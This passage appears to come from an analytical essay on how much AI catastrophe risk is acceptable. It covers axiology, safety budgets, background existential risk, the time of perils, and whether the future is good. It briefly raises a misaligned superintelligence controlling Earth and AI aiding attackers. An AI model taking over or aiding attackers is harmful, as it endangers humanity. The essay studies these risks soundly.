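| Critical level at half of future people's average welfare | 5 × A1 | 7.4% |
| Critical level at 90% of their average welfare | 1 × A1 | 22% |
| Average, with a large background population exactly as well off as future people | 0 | 44% |
| Person-affecting | 0 | 44% |

If future people are worth 1,000 times A1, the cutoff on the total view is 0.04 percent. A critical range gives two cutoffs. If the range runs from zero to the average welfare of future people, going ahead is better at risks below 4.0 percent and worse above 44 percent, and neither option is better in between.

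No plausible change in the other inputs has such a large effect. When F is zero, better medicine or a lower discount rate can at most multiply the cutoff by 2.3, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. If future people are not counted, the cutoff falls to 4.0 percent only if successful AI adds about four years to average life expectancy instead of 1,360, and to 0.04 percent only if it adds two weeks. Among the earlier inputs, gamma came closest. Raising it from 1.01 to 3 divided Jones's cutoff by about 18 when AI brought only faster growth, while raising F from zero to 1,000 times A1 divides the cutoff by 1,001.

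Such large values of F require a lower discount rate between generations than within a person's life. At a 3 percent discount rate, F could be 10 times A1 only if the population grew by about 2.7 percent a year forever. Thorstad (2023) also argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that other dangers and realistic population dynamics make the future much less valuable than leading estimates suggest. F also matters less if AI would improve the future it puts at risk.

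Someone unsure which axiology is right could average over them. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord show that as the number of lives grows, this method increasingly favours the choices of the total and critical-level views, even for someone who thinks those views are probably wrong. Suppose an analyst gives a 1 percent chance to the total view, under which F is 1,000 times A1, and the other 99 percent to a person-affecting view. The average F is 10 times A1, so the cutoff is again 4.0 percent.

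This average assumes that a unit of value means the same thing in both theories. It also lets a theory that the analyst almost certainly rejects determine the decision. An alternative is a "moral parliament", in which each theory is represented by delegates in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates bargain with each other. A theory with 1 percent of the delegates would have some influence but could not determine the result alone.

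### Safety budgets with future generations

Counting even one future generation can raise a safety budget considerably. Jones leaves future people out of his main calculation, then adds a generation the size of today's population. He values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40. For a 1 percent risk, the best budget rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. In simulations that vary the other inputs, the average budget rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent. The share of simulations in which the best budget is zero falls from 33 to 15 percent.

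Jones describes this as equivalent to tripling the value of life, but exactly tripling it in his equation gives about 27 percent. The published figure is higher, apparently because the ten-year wait before the danger arrives reduces the value of living people's remaining lives but not the value of newborns' lives.

As discussed earlier, he also seems to count only one year of spending toward the cost in his budgets. The table extends his equation to more generations and shows the effect of counting all ten years of spending.

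| Future generations counted | Best budget, Jones's equation | Best budget, counting all ten years' costs | Share of removable risk removed by the corrected budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 29.5% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 10 | 49% | 27% | 84% |
| 100 | 68% | 49% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 68% | 99% |

In the corrected version, counting the first future generation determines whether society should spend anything. Counting later ones mostly raises the amount, with less and less effect on safety. Going from 10 to 1,000 generations raises the budget by 41 percent of GDP but lowers the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the budget for 10 generations already removes most of the risk that money can remove.

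### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* considers a far larger future. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and that each could support 10 billion people. Every second of delay in settling the supercluster would then mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives, or about 10^29 if computers could run human minds.

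Bostrom argues that, on the total view, reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying. If people could use galaxies for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of the total value. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing everything would reduce the expected value by the same amount. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

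That is the longest delay worth accepting for such a reduction, not the best delay for AI. Take the earlier example with a 50 percent initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, where the best delay for people alive today is 9.4 years. To maximize the expected value of a billion-year future, people should wait until the yearly fall in risk is only about one in a billion, which takes about 170 years. If research removed just 1 percent of the risk a year, the best delay would be about 1,500 years, whereas Bostrom's model for people alive today recommends launching immediately. (These figures ignore other dangers during the wait, which could make such long delays much less attractive.)

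Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing mostly recommends modest delays because it counts only existing people. He writes that he limited it this way because a full analysis would be too complex for one article, and examining one perspective at a time can still clarify the choice. In the opening note online, he adds that he had planned to analyse the impersonal perspective, which includes possible future generations, but set it aside to keep the text from "ballooning" and might never return to it.

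The two papers are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. The 2003 paper already noted that, on a person-affecting view, each living person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which would make preventing it very important but not the only priority. If living people had even a small chance of surviving to enjoy a much better future, they would also have a reason to want technology sooner. Someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

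In the comments on Bostrom's 2026 paper, a critic objected that the choice of ethical framework "trivially overdetermines the answer" and argued that an analysis based on the interests of people alive today should not ignore humanity's future, because they care about it. Another commenter replied that people are having fewer children and that politics is mostly about the living. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, bases his case for faster AI largely on faster medical progress and greater prosperity for billions of people alive today.

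Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 percent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when the researchers asked them to assume that future life would be much better than life today. People evidently have some concern for the future, but its strength depends so much on the question that it would be hard to derive a value of F from their answers.

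### Spending that benefits people alive today

F matters less for much safety spending than these calculations suggest. Shulman and Thornley consider spending less than $400 billion over ten years on US programmes against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They assume the programmes would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of under 9 billion, this would cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save an expected 181,500 American lives.

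At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, that benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so their benefit alone is $517 billion, which is more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, and that would make the benefits more than five times the cost. Also using $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate would make them more than 20 times the cost.

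The reduction in risk is their judgement, and the spending would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points. Most of the money would go to biosecurity and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance, so the favourable ratio for the whole set is weak evidence of the value of the AI work itself. At their most cautious values, though, $10 billion of AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by one in 65,000.

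Lewis reached a more modest conclusion about existential risk in general. Counting only people alive in 2018, Lewis estimated that reducing the risk would cost about $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The estimate assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over a century and that $1 billion a year would remove a hundredth of that risk. The cost compares well with healthcare in rich countries but badly with the best global health programmes. A commenter on Lewis's post assumed instead that AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that a one-off $1 billion could remove a hundredth of that risk, which gave a cost of $125 per life.

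Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government guided by the total view would not reduce existential risk much further than one guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The cheapest ways to protect humanity's future already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and programmes make less difference once others are in place. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10 percent chance that an escape causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. The first measure adopted would lower the total risk by half a percentage point, but the other would then lower it by only a quarter of a point.

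Refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization are an exception. They would save few people alive today but could allow all future generations to exist. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund them to the extent that living people are willing to pay for them. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year.

### When the population does not recover

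Extinction seems uniquely bad on the total view because it prevents all later generations from existing. Parfit therefore thought the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 99 percent. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) point out that this comparison assumes the population would recover from the smaller catastrophe.

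One measure of a catastrophe divides the percentage of all present and future lives it would eliminate by the percentage of living people it would kill. For extinction, this ratio is 1. If half of humanity dies, the ratio is close to zero if the population soon recovers, and 1 if the population remains half as large as it would have been.

Whether the population recovers from a catastrophe depends on how many children the survivors have. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land and higher incomes, so they have more children until the population recovers. If social norms determine family size, survivors have families of the same size as before and the loss is permanent. In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh the benefits of having children against the cost. A shortage of workers raises wages, so parents give up more income for time spent raising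 children. With Alexandrie and Eden's settings, a catastrophe that kills more than 13 percent of people reduces the long-run population by a larger percentage than it kills.

The result is more robust if a catastrophe destroys people and capital in the same proportion. Suppose a war kills half of humanity and destroys half of all factories, homes and usable land. Each survivor has the same resources and earns the same wage as before, so standard economic models predict that family size will not change and the population will stay half as large.

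Counting future people doesn't always make a 10 percent chance of extinction worse than the certain loss of 10 percent of humanity. If that loss includes a tenth of all capital and is permanent, the expected loss is 10 percent of all future lives in both cases.

By the same logic, saving a life permanently increases the population if the person also receives an average share of the world's capital. Alexandrie and Eden estimate the cost at $45,000, of which $5,000 pays for bed nets against malaria and $40,000 for the capital. If humanity's future contains 10^24 lives, this saves about 1,000 times as many lives per dollar as a published estimate for biosecurity. They do not take the figure literally, because it requires the same model of family size to hold indefinitely. (The work appeared in 2025 as a chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, in the book *Essays on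 Longtermism*.)

Alexandrie and Eden's comparison between catastrophes also assumes that governments already divide their spending in the best way for living people, so that the last dollar spent on each danger does those people equal good. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend far too little on global catastrophes even when only the benefits to living people are counted. If so, preventing extinction could still be the best use of additional money. Alexandrie and Eden also acknowledge that Malthusian conditions could return, for instance if AI-driven growth runs into limits on energy or land, in which case populations would recover from smaller disasters.

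This result affects how to divide money between catastrophes, but it doesn't reduce F or raise the cutoff for acceptable AI risk. Extinction would still destroy the whole future, even if other disasters would permanently destroy part of it.

### Which decisions depend on axiology

The break-even value of F is the useful number for choosing between building AI and never building it. The table gives this value for the worked example at 3 percent. The last column assumes each future life is worth A1 and about 130 million people are born each year, as now.

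| Risk of AI catastrophe | Break-even value of F | Years of births needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 441 × A1 | 27,000 |
| 1% | 43 × A1 | 2,700 |
| 5% | 7.8 × A1 | 480 |
| 10% | 3.4 × A1 | 210 |
| 30% | 0.5 × A1 | 29 |

At a 10 percent risk, someone who gives people born in the next 250 years the same weight as people alive today should reject AI, while someone who counts only people alive today should accept it. Above a 44 percent risk, both should reject it.

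Population axiology matters less when a safety programme's benefits to living people already exceed its cost. Counting future people then makes the best budget larger and may shift money towards refuges and AI safety and away from preventing nuclear war, which could kill billions but would probably leave survivors. Counting future people determines whether to spend anything only when the benefits to living people fall just short of the cost, as in the corrected version of Jones's budget.

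People with different population axiologies may agree to pause but disagree about when to end the pause. In the example with a 50 percent initial risk, waiting is better at first on both the person-affecting view and the total view. After 9.4 years, people who count only the living would launch, while those who count a billion-year future would keep waiting.

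## Other existential risks and AI's protective value

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity while people wait for safer AI. This background existential risk, the risk from sources other than AI, makes waiting more dangerous, especially if safe AI would protect people from the other threats. It also makes AI safety work less valuable because it shortens the future that the work would preserve.

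### How long to wait when waiting is dangerous

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarizes in his paper on timing, finds the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of long-term survival. It assumes that successful AI would end all background risk. Let b be the yearly background hazard, S the chance that humanity survives until the launch, and P the chance that the launch then causes an AI catastrophe. The chance of surviving both dangers is

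S × (1 − P).

Each year of waiting lowers S by a fraction b. Safety research meanwhile lowers P by some amount ΔP, which raises 1 − P by a fraction ΔP/(1 − P). Waiting is worthwhile as long as

ΔP/(1 − P) > b.

People should therefore launch once the yearly percentage gain in the chance of success has fallen to the background hazard. If research reduces the risk at a constant continuous rate r, ΔP is rP, and the best time to launch is when

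P = b/(b + r).

Bostrom's own waiting rule also compares the safety gained by waiting with the danger endured in the meantime, but it uses the death rate of individuals instead of the hazard to humanity. Gan makes the same comparison to value a month's pause.

The table applies Binder's rule to an initial AI risk of 50 percent. The first row includes only natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

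| Background hazard per year | Risk at launch, research removes 10% a year | Best wait | Risk at launch, research removes 1% a year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 102 years | 0.01% | 834 years |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years | 1.0% | 391 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years | 9.0% | 170 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years | 49.9% | 3 months |

Without background risk, protecting a billion-year future called for waits of about 170 and 1,500 years at these two rates of research. A background hazard of 0.1 percent a year shortens them to 38 and 170 years. The waits are still long, partly because the model gives no weight to people who die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The model also assumes that research keeps removing the same share of the remaining risk for decades. If research stopped helping, launching even a very dangerous AI would be better than waiting under the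 model, because a constant background hazard would eventually destroy humanity anyway.

Successful AI might remove only part of the background risk. Suppose the aim is to maximize humanity's expected lifespan. If AI halved a background risk of 0.1 percent a year instead of eliminating it, the acceptable risk at launch would also halve, to about 0.5 percent, and the best time to wait before launch would rise from 38 to 44 years. If AI left the other dangers unchanged or made them worse, people who cared only about humanity's lifespan would never launch it.

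A government may also care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it put its own chance of being destroyed at 1 percent a year, it would launch AI once the risk from AI fell to 8.7 percent. If humanity as a whole faced a 0.1 percent yearly chance of destruction, it should wait until the risk from AI fell to 0.9 percent. A new safety technique that cut this risk from 12 to 8 percent could therefore lead the government to launch AI when doing so was still far too dangerous for everyone else.

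### How large is the background risk?

Natural dangers contribute very little to existential risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate, based on the record of past catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species, that the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000.

Estimates that include human-made dangers are much higher. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* cites several. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100.

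Both totals include AI, so they overstate the background risk. If AI accounted for half of Ord's figure, the remaining risk would be about 0.1 percent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use 0.1 percent for today's hazard, to match the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 figure. This agreement only weakly supports the number, since neither figure comes from a count of past disasters.

Estimates for a single danger can differ even more. Thorstad discusses three methods that other researchers used to estimate the rate of biological catastrophes that would end humanity if nobody did more to prevent them. The estimates ranged from 0.0000016 to 0.02 per century, a difference of more than 10,000-fold.

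Whether AI would reduce these dangers is also uncertain. Bostrom argues that aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons, and that the risk from other technologies seems likely to rise without it. Both effects are plausible, but he doesn't estimate their size. The same abilities could also help attackers. Jones gives the example of someone using AI to hack a virology laboratory. Even technology designed for protection can add to the danger. Ord opposes research on deflecting asteroids because he thinks people would be more likely to direct one towards Earth than away from it.

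The answer may also change as AI improves. Suppose weaker AI helps attackers first, raising the background hazard from 0.1 to 1 percent a year, and only superintelligence would bring it down again. In the example where research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, the best wait would fall from 38 to 17 years. If a pause also kept attackers from getting the weaker systems, there would be a stronger case for a longer wait.

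### The worked example with protective AI

Protection against other dangers puts a floor under the risk cutoff on the total view. So far, the worked example has mostly treated F0 and F1 as equal. Suppose instead that other dangers would cost 10 percent of the future's value and that successful AI would remove them. Then F0 = 0.9 × F1, and the cutoff is

x* = (A1 − A0 + 0.1 × F1) / (A1 + F1).

At the 3 percent discount rate within people's lives, A0 is 18.2 years and A1 is 32.6. If F1 is 10 times A1, the cutoff is 13 percent, compared with 4 percent if AI didn't reduce other existential risks. As F1 grows, the lives of people now alive matter less, and the cutoff approaches 10 percent, the share of the future that AI would save.

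| F1 | AI doesn't change other risks | AI saves 1% of the future | AI saves 10% | Other risks are worse with AI (F0 = 1.02 × F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × A1 | 22% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| 10 × A1 | 4.0% | 4.9% | 13% | 2.2% |
| 100 × A1 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 10.3% | No risk acceptable |
| 1,000 × A1 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 10.0% | No risk acceptable |

The total view therefore no longer rules out every appreciable risk, but its conclusion depends heavily on whether AI reduces other dangers. In the last column, AI makes those dangers slightly worse, so anyone who values the future at more than 22 times A1 should reject AI even if AI itself could never cause a catastrophe.

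A background risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up over a century to roughly the 10 percent in this example. However, the 10 percent cutoff applies only to a choice between building AI now and never building it. A one-year delay adds about 0.1 percentage points of background risk, so it is worthwhile if it lowers a 10 percent AI risk by even 0.2 points.

### Why a dangerous future is worth less to protect

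If people go on facing other dangers after surviving AI, they have less of a future to lose. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts with a world in which each century that humanity survives is worth v and each carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth only four centuries if existential risk is 20 percent per century, but almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1 percent.

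If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, the value of this century plus everything expected after it. Multiplying the two gives fv. The r cancels out because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but also shortens the expected future. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent per century.

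Half a century of life for all of humanity is still a great deal, though far less than the trillions of lives that often appear in arguments for reducing existential risk. The result gives no reason to neglect cheap safety measures.

Thorstad also considers what happens if the value of each century grows linearly over time. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth half a century at a 20 percent risk and 50 centuries at a 0.2 percent risk. Growth therefore makes protection more valuable, but mainly for people who think the risk is low. Under another assumption, a single action removes a tenth of the risk in every future century, but this is still worth only five-ninths of a century at a 20 percent risk.

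*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* applies this reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save an expected 100 million lives, if humanity could otherwise last a billion years. Thorstad replies that humanity has even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long only if extinction risk is below about two in a million per century. Actions taken today might reduce the risk this century, but they are much less likely to control it over the next ten million centuries.

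Another of his examples is a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would permanently lower biological risk by 1 percent. With one set of risk estimates, the original analysis gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If other dangers bring the total risk to humanity to 20 percent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. That may still be acceptable to a rich country, but the best global health programmes save a year of life for around $100.

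### The time of perils

Many people who expect high existential risk this century also expect it to fall later. On this "time of perils" view, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself but will eventually learn to control that power. Surviving the dangerous period would then make a long future possible, which makes protection much more valuable.

Thorstad's extended model has N dangerous centuries with risk r, after which the risk falls permanently to a lower level. If V is the value of the safe future, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

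fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r (1 − r)^(N−1) V.

The second term can be very large, but it shrinks quickly if the danger lasts a long time, because humanity then probably won't reach the safe period. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20 percent.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries of life | 0.4 | 0.1 |
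| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for the case with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 percent, but the paper's table and formula give 16.)

Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon or fall so far. Some proponents hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how this would lower the risk several hundredfold. Others expect space settlement to help. It would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural existential risk at only one in 10,000 per century, and a misaligned superintelligence that controlled the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars.

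*High risk, low reward* mentions in a footnote that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage other risks, but sets the possibility aside. This case matters most for the decision about AI. The next table shows the cutoffs in the worked example if 130 million people are born each year, each future life is worth A1, and later generations count as much as the present one.

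| Background risk per century without AI | With successful AI | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% forever | 0.1% forever | 0.03% |
| 20% forever | 20% forever | 6% |
| 20% this century, then 0.1% | 0.1% forever | 20% |
| 20% forever | 0.1% forever | 99.6% |

These four analysts could share the same moral view and the same forecast of AI risk, and differ only on how long the background danger would last without AI. AI is worth at most a 20 percent risk if that danger would soon pass anyway, but almost any risk if AI is the only way out of permanent danger. An analyst who uses the bottom row, however, has to explain why nothing else, including safer and weaker AI, could ever lower the background risk.

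### Does faster growth make the world safer?

Economic growth could provide another way out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the same two dangers as Gan, but for technology as a whole. State risk comes from living with dangerous technologies that already exist, and transition risk comes from developing new ones.

Faster progress lowers the total state risk, because society spends less time at each dangerous level. Permanent stagnation is the worst option because the risk keeps accumulating. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1-in-22,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

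But faster growth doesn't guarantee survival unless the hazard eventually falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect wealth to make it fall. Richer people have more to lose, as in Jones's models, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if gamma is above 1. Otherwise extra consumption stays too attractive for safety spending to reduce the hazard fast enough.

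They illustrate this with a gamma of 1.5 and a hazard of 0.1 percent today, which rises for about 25 years before it falls. In this example, humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden jump to the technology of ten years later would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip a decade of danger.

This model addresses part of Thorstad's criticism. Thorstad had objected that Aschenbrenner's earlier version treated consumption as the source of danger, although people worry mainly about new technologies. In the 2024 version, the hazard depends directly on technology. Thorstad also objected that governments may not spend the right amount on safety, and that disagreement remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their results assume good policy, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy falls far short of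 that.

Transition risk is more relevant to an AI launch. If developing each new technology carries the same risk whenever it happens, faster development doesn't change the total risk, and stopping before a dangerous step is safest. If developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them in turn, faster development can increase the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the abstract of a newer version that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

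2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, treats the newer version as refuting calls for a technological pause. That conclusion is too broad, because the 2024 version mostly analyses what happens when all technologies advance faster together, and a society can pause one while the rest continue. In one of the paper's examples, protective tools improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up everything else turns a chance of survival into certain catastrophe. A developer that sped up AI without speeding up safety research would be in a similar position. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes the related point that if transformative AI is near, a few years in which protective technologies advance ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable.

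### Paying to prevent several catastrophes

A government that faces AI, pandemics and nuclear war also has to decide how much to spend on each. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) uses an example of two disasters that people would survive to show that adding up separate cost-benefit analyses can give the wrong answer.

Two disasters are each certain to halve future consumption unless society pays to prevent them, gamma is 2, and there is no discounting. If only one disaster threatened, people would give up as much as 33 percent of their current and future consumption to prevent it. When both threaten, they would give up 40 percent to prevent just one, because they expect the other to make them poorer and each remaining dollar matters more. But they would give up only 60 percent to prevent both, rather than twice 40 percent, because each further sacrifice hurts more than the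 last.

If preventing each of two disasters costs 35 percent of consumption, both projects pass a separate cost-benefit test, but society does best to prevent only one. Small projects don't have this problem, because they hardly change how much people have left to spend. Some of the AI safety budgets in Jones's model are large enough for the problem to matter. Martin and Pindyck also give an example with three disasters in which it is best to prevent two and leave the one whose prevention would bring the largest benefit.

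Extinction risks interact differently, because a person saved from one can still die in another. Suppose AI and engineered pandemics each carry an independent 10 percent risk of extinction, so humanity has an 81 percent chance of surviving both. Removing either risk raises that chance by 9 percentage points, but removing both raises it by 19, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. A government that has already paid for pandemic defences therefore gains a little more from AI safety work, although giving up another dollar of consumption is also a greater loss because less consumption remains.

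## Whether the long-term future is good or bad

So far, the worked example has counted the lives of future generations as a benefit of preventing extinction. But future people might live under a permanent dictatorship or take factory farming to other planets. An analyst who takes these possibilities seriously has to average over good and bad futures. The sign of the future is positive if this average contains more good than bad, and negative otherwise.

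### The worked example with an uncertain sign

At the 3 percent discount rate within people's lives, A0 is 18.2 years and A1 is 32.6. Suppose the long-term future will be either good, worth 10 times A1 on the total view, or equally bad, worth −10 times A1. AI doesn't change the odds, so F0 and F1 have the same value, F. If p is the chance of a good future,

F = 10 × A1 × p − 10 × A1 × (1 − p) = 10 × A1 × (2p − 1),

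and the risk cutoff is (A1 − A0)/(A1 + F), as before.

| Chance of a good future | Cutoff, future worth ±10 × A1 | Cutoff, future worth ±1,000 × A1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 80% | 6.3% | 0.07% |
| 60% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 51% | 37% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 44% |
| 49% | 55% | Extinction rated an improvement |
| 40% | Extinction rated an improvement | Extinction rated an improvement |

Pessimism raises the cutoff because a catastrophe destroys less value if the future is likely to be bad. At even odds, the good and bad futures cancel out, and the cutoff is the same as for someone who ignores future people. At a 40 percent chance of a good future, F is −2 times A1, which outweighs everything that living people would gain from AI. This makes the denominator negative, so the cutoff is no longer meaningful and the calculation favours going ahead however dangerous AI is.

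The results change sharply near even odds because F is a small difference between two large numbers. In the smaller future, each percentage point in the probability of a good future changes F by 6.5 years of life for every living person. Raising that probability to 55 percent halves the cutoff to 22 percent, while at 47 percent certain extinction already comes out better than carrying on without AI. In the larger future, moving from 50 to 50.1 percent has the same effect as moving from 50 to 60 percent in the smaller one, and nobody can estimate these odds that precisely.

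The weight given to suffering matters as much as the odds of a good future. If those odds are 80 percent and the bad future is exactly as bad as the good one is good, the cutoff is 6.3 percent. The cutoff rises to 15 percent if the bad future counts three times as much, and to 44 percent if it counts four times as much. At five times, extinction again comes out as an improvement. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether humanity's survival is desirable.

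### Reasons to expect a good future

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz first extrapolate from today's world and get no clear answer about whether the future will be good. Most people seem content with their lives. But most farmed animals live on factory farms, and there are at least 100 million insects and spiders for every human, many of which probably live briefly and die painfully. In their model, spreading this mix of animals through space is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so a bee counts for about 1/86,000 of a person by the first method and 1/290 by the second. They have little confidence in the model's other assumptions, and changing those could also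 switch the result between good and bad.

Their main argument is about what the people or machines in control of the future will want. These agents might share the values we would hold after careful reflection, or they might care about things we are indifferent to. They are much less likely to want exactly what we abhor, because that is a tiny part of the range of possible goals. So if powerful agents mostly get what they want, the future should contain more good than bad.

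This is a better argument against widespread deliberate cruelty than against harm as a side effect. People built factory farms to produce cheap meat, not to hurt animals. Future agents could be just as careless with digital minds (minds run on computers, whose welfare might matter morally) created as workers or for experiments. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that even a little concern for such minds could do a lot of good. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, but designers could give digital workers pleasant lives. Even a few altruists might create enough very happy minds to outweigh the harm others cause through indifference. That depends on how many agents would use the same technology for threats or revenge, and on whether happiness can make up for extreme suffering at all.

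They conclude that humanity's spread into space would be good according to most views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not an overwhelming majority of them. The main exceptions are views that give much more weight to suffering.

### Doubts about the future

*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis 2022) argues that this case leaves out much of the evidence. The essay lists arguments on both sides and scores them. Living standards have risen and violence has declined, but this progress has mostly benefited humans, and factory farming grew during the same period. The most numerous minds of the future may be small, strange and politically powerless, and people have so far shown very little concern for such minds. Someone could also threaten to torture simulated people to extort resources from a rival.

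Anthis combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative 40 percent, weakly positive 30 percent, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe different ways of adding up one person's judgements, or other people's, so they can't be used as the chance of a good future in the worked example. They do suggest that a thoughtful person can go through the arguments without becoming confident that the future's value is positive.

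Part of the disagreement is about whether good things are harder to create than bad ones. If a valuable life needs freedom, friendship, knowledge and much else at once, most possible futures will lack something important. But intense pain is terrible by itself. An analyst who accepts this asymmetry should estimate a lower value for the future, even if most people in it mean well.

Another part is purely moral. The total view implies that enough lives barely worth living could make up for any number of lives of pure agony. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and some reject it by holding that no amount of happiness can compensate for the worst suffering. On this view, the future could be bad even if happy lives outnumbered miserable ones by a million to one. It also implies that a nearly perfect world might be worse than an empty one, which many people find equally hard to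 believe.

### Can aversion to risk favour extinction?

Someone who expects the future to be good might still find it too risky. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) combines the total view with Buchak's rule for giving unlikely improvements less weight. It raises the probabilities to the power of 1.5, rather than squaring them as the cautious person in the beach example did. Someone with this attitude to risk finds a guaranteed 35 units of some good about as attractive as a coin flip between 100 units and nothing.

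The table shows his four possible futures, with values in years of extremely happy life. The last column follows from his formula.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight after risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

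A donation that lowers the extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 raises the chances of the other three futures in proportion. By ordinary expected value, it gains about a billion years of very happy life. A risk-averse person would judge it harmful, because they give the miserable future almost five times the weight of the happy one, even though the miserable future is 100 times less likely. By their weighting, a donation that hastened extinction would be better than one that helped prevent it or no donation at all.

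The result depends heavily on the long happy future being so unlikely. With Pettigrew's numbers, fairly mild risk aversion, with an exponent of about 1.4, is enough to reverse the recommendation. If the happy future had a 10 percent chance and the miserable one 0.1 percent, the happy future would still be 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but reversing the recommendation would take an exponent of about 3. Someone with that exponent would value the coin flip for 100 units at only 12.5 units.

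Pettigrew also argues that people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously, because their choice affects people who do. He imagines a mountain guide roped to seven other climbers, and thinks the guide should turn back if three of the eight would rather do so than risk serious injury. Pettigrew does not endorse extinction. He expects many readers to take the conclusion as proof that one of the premises is wrong, and is undecided himself about what to conclude.

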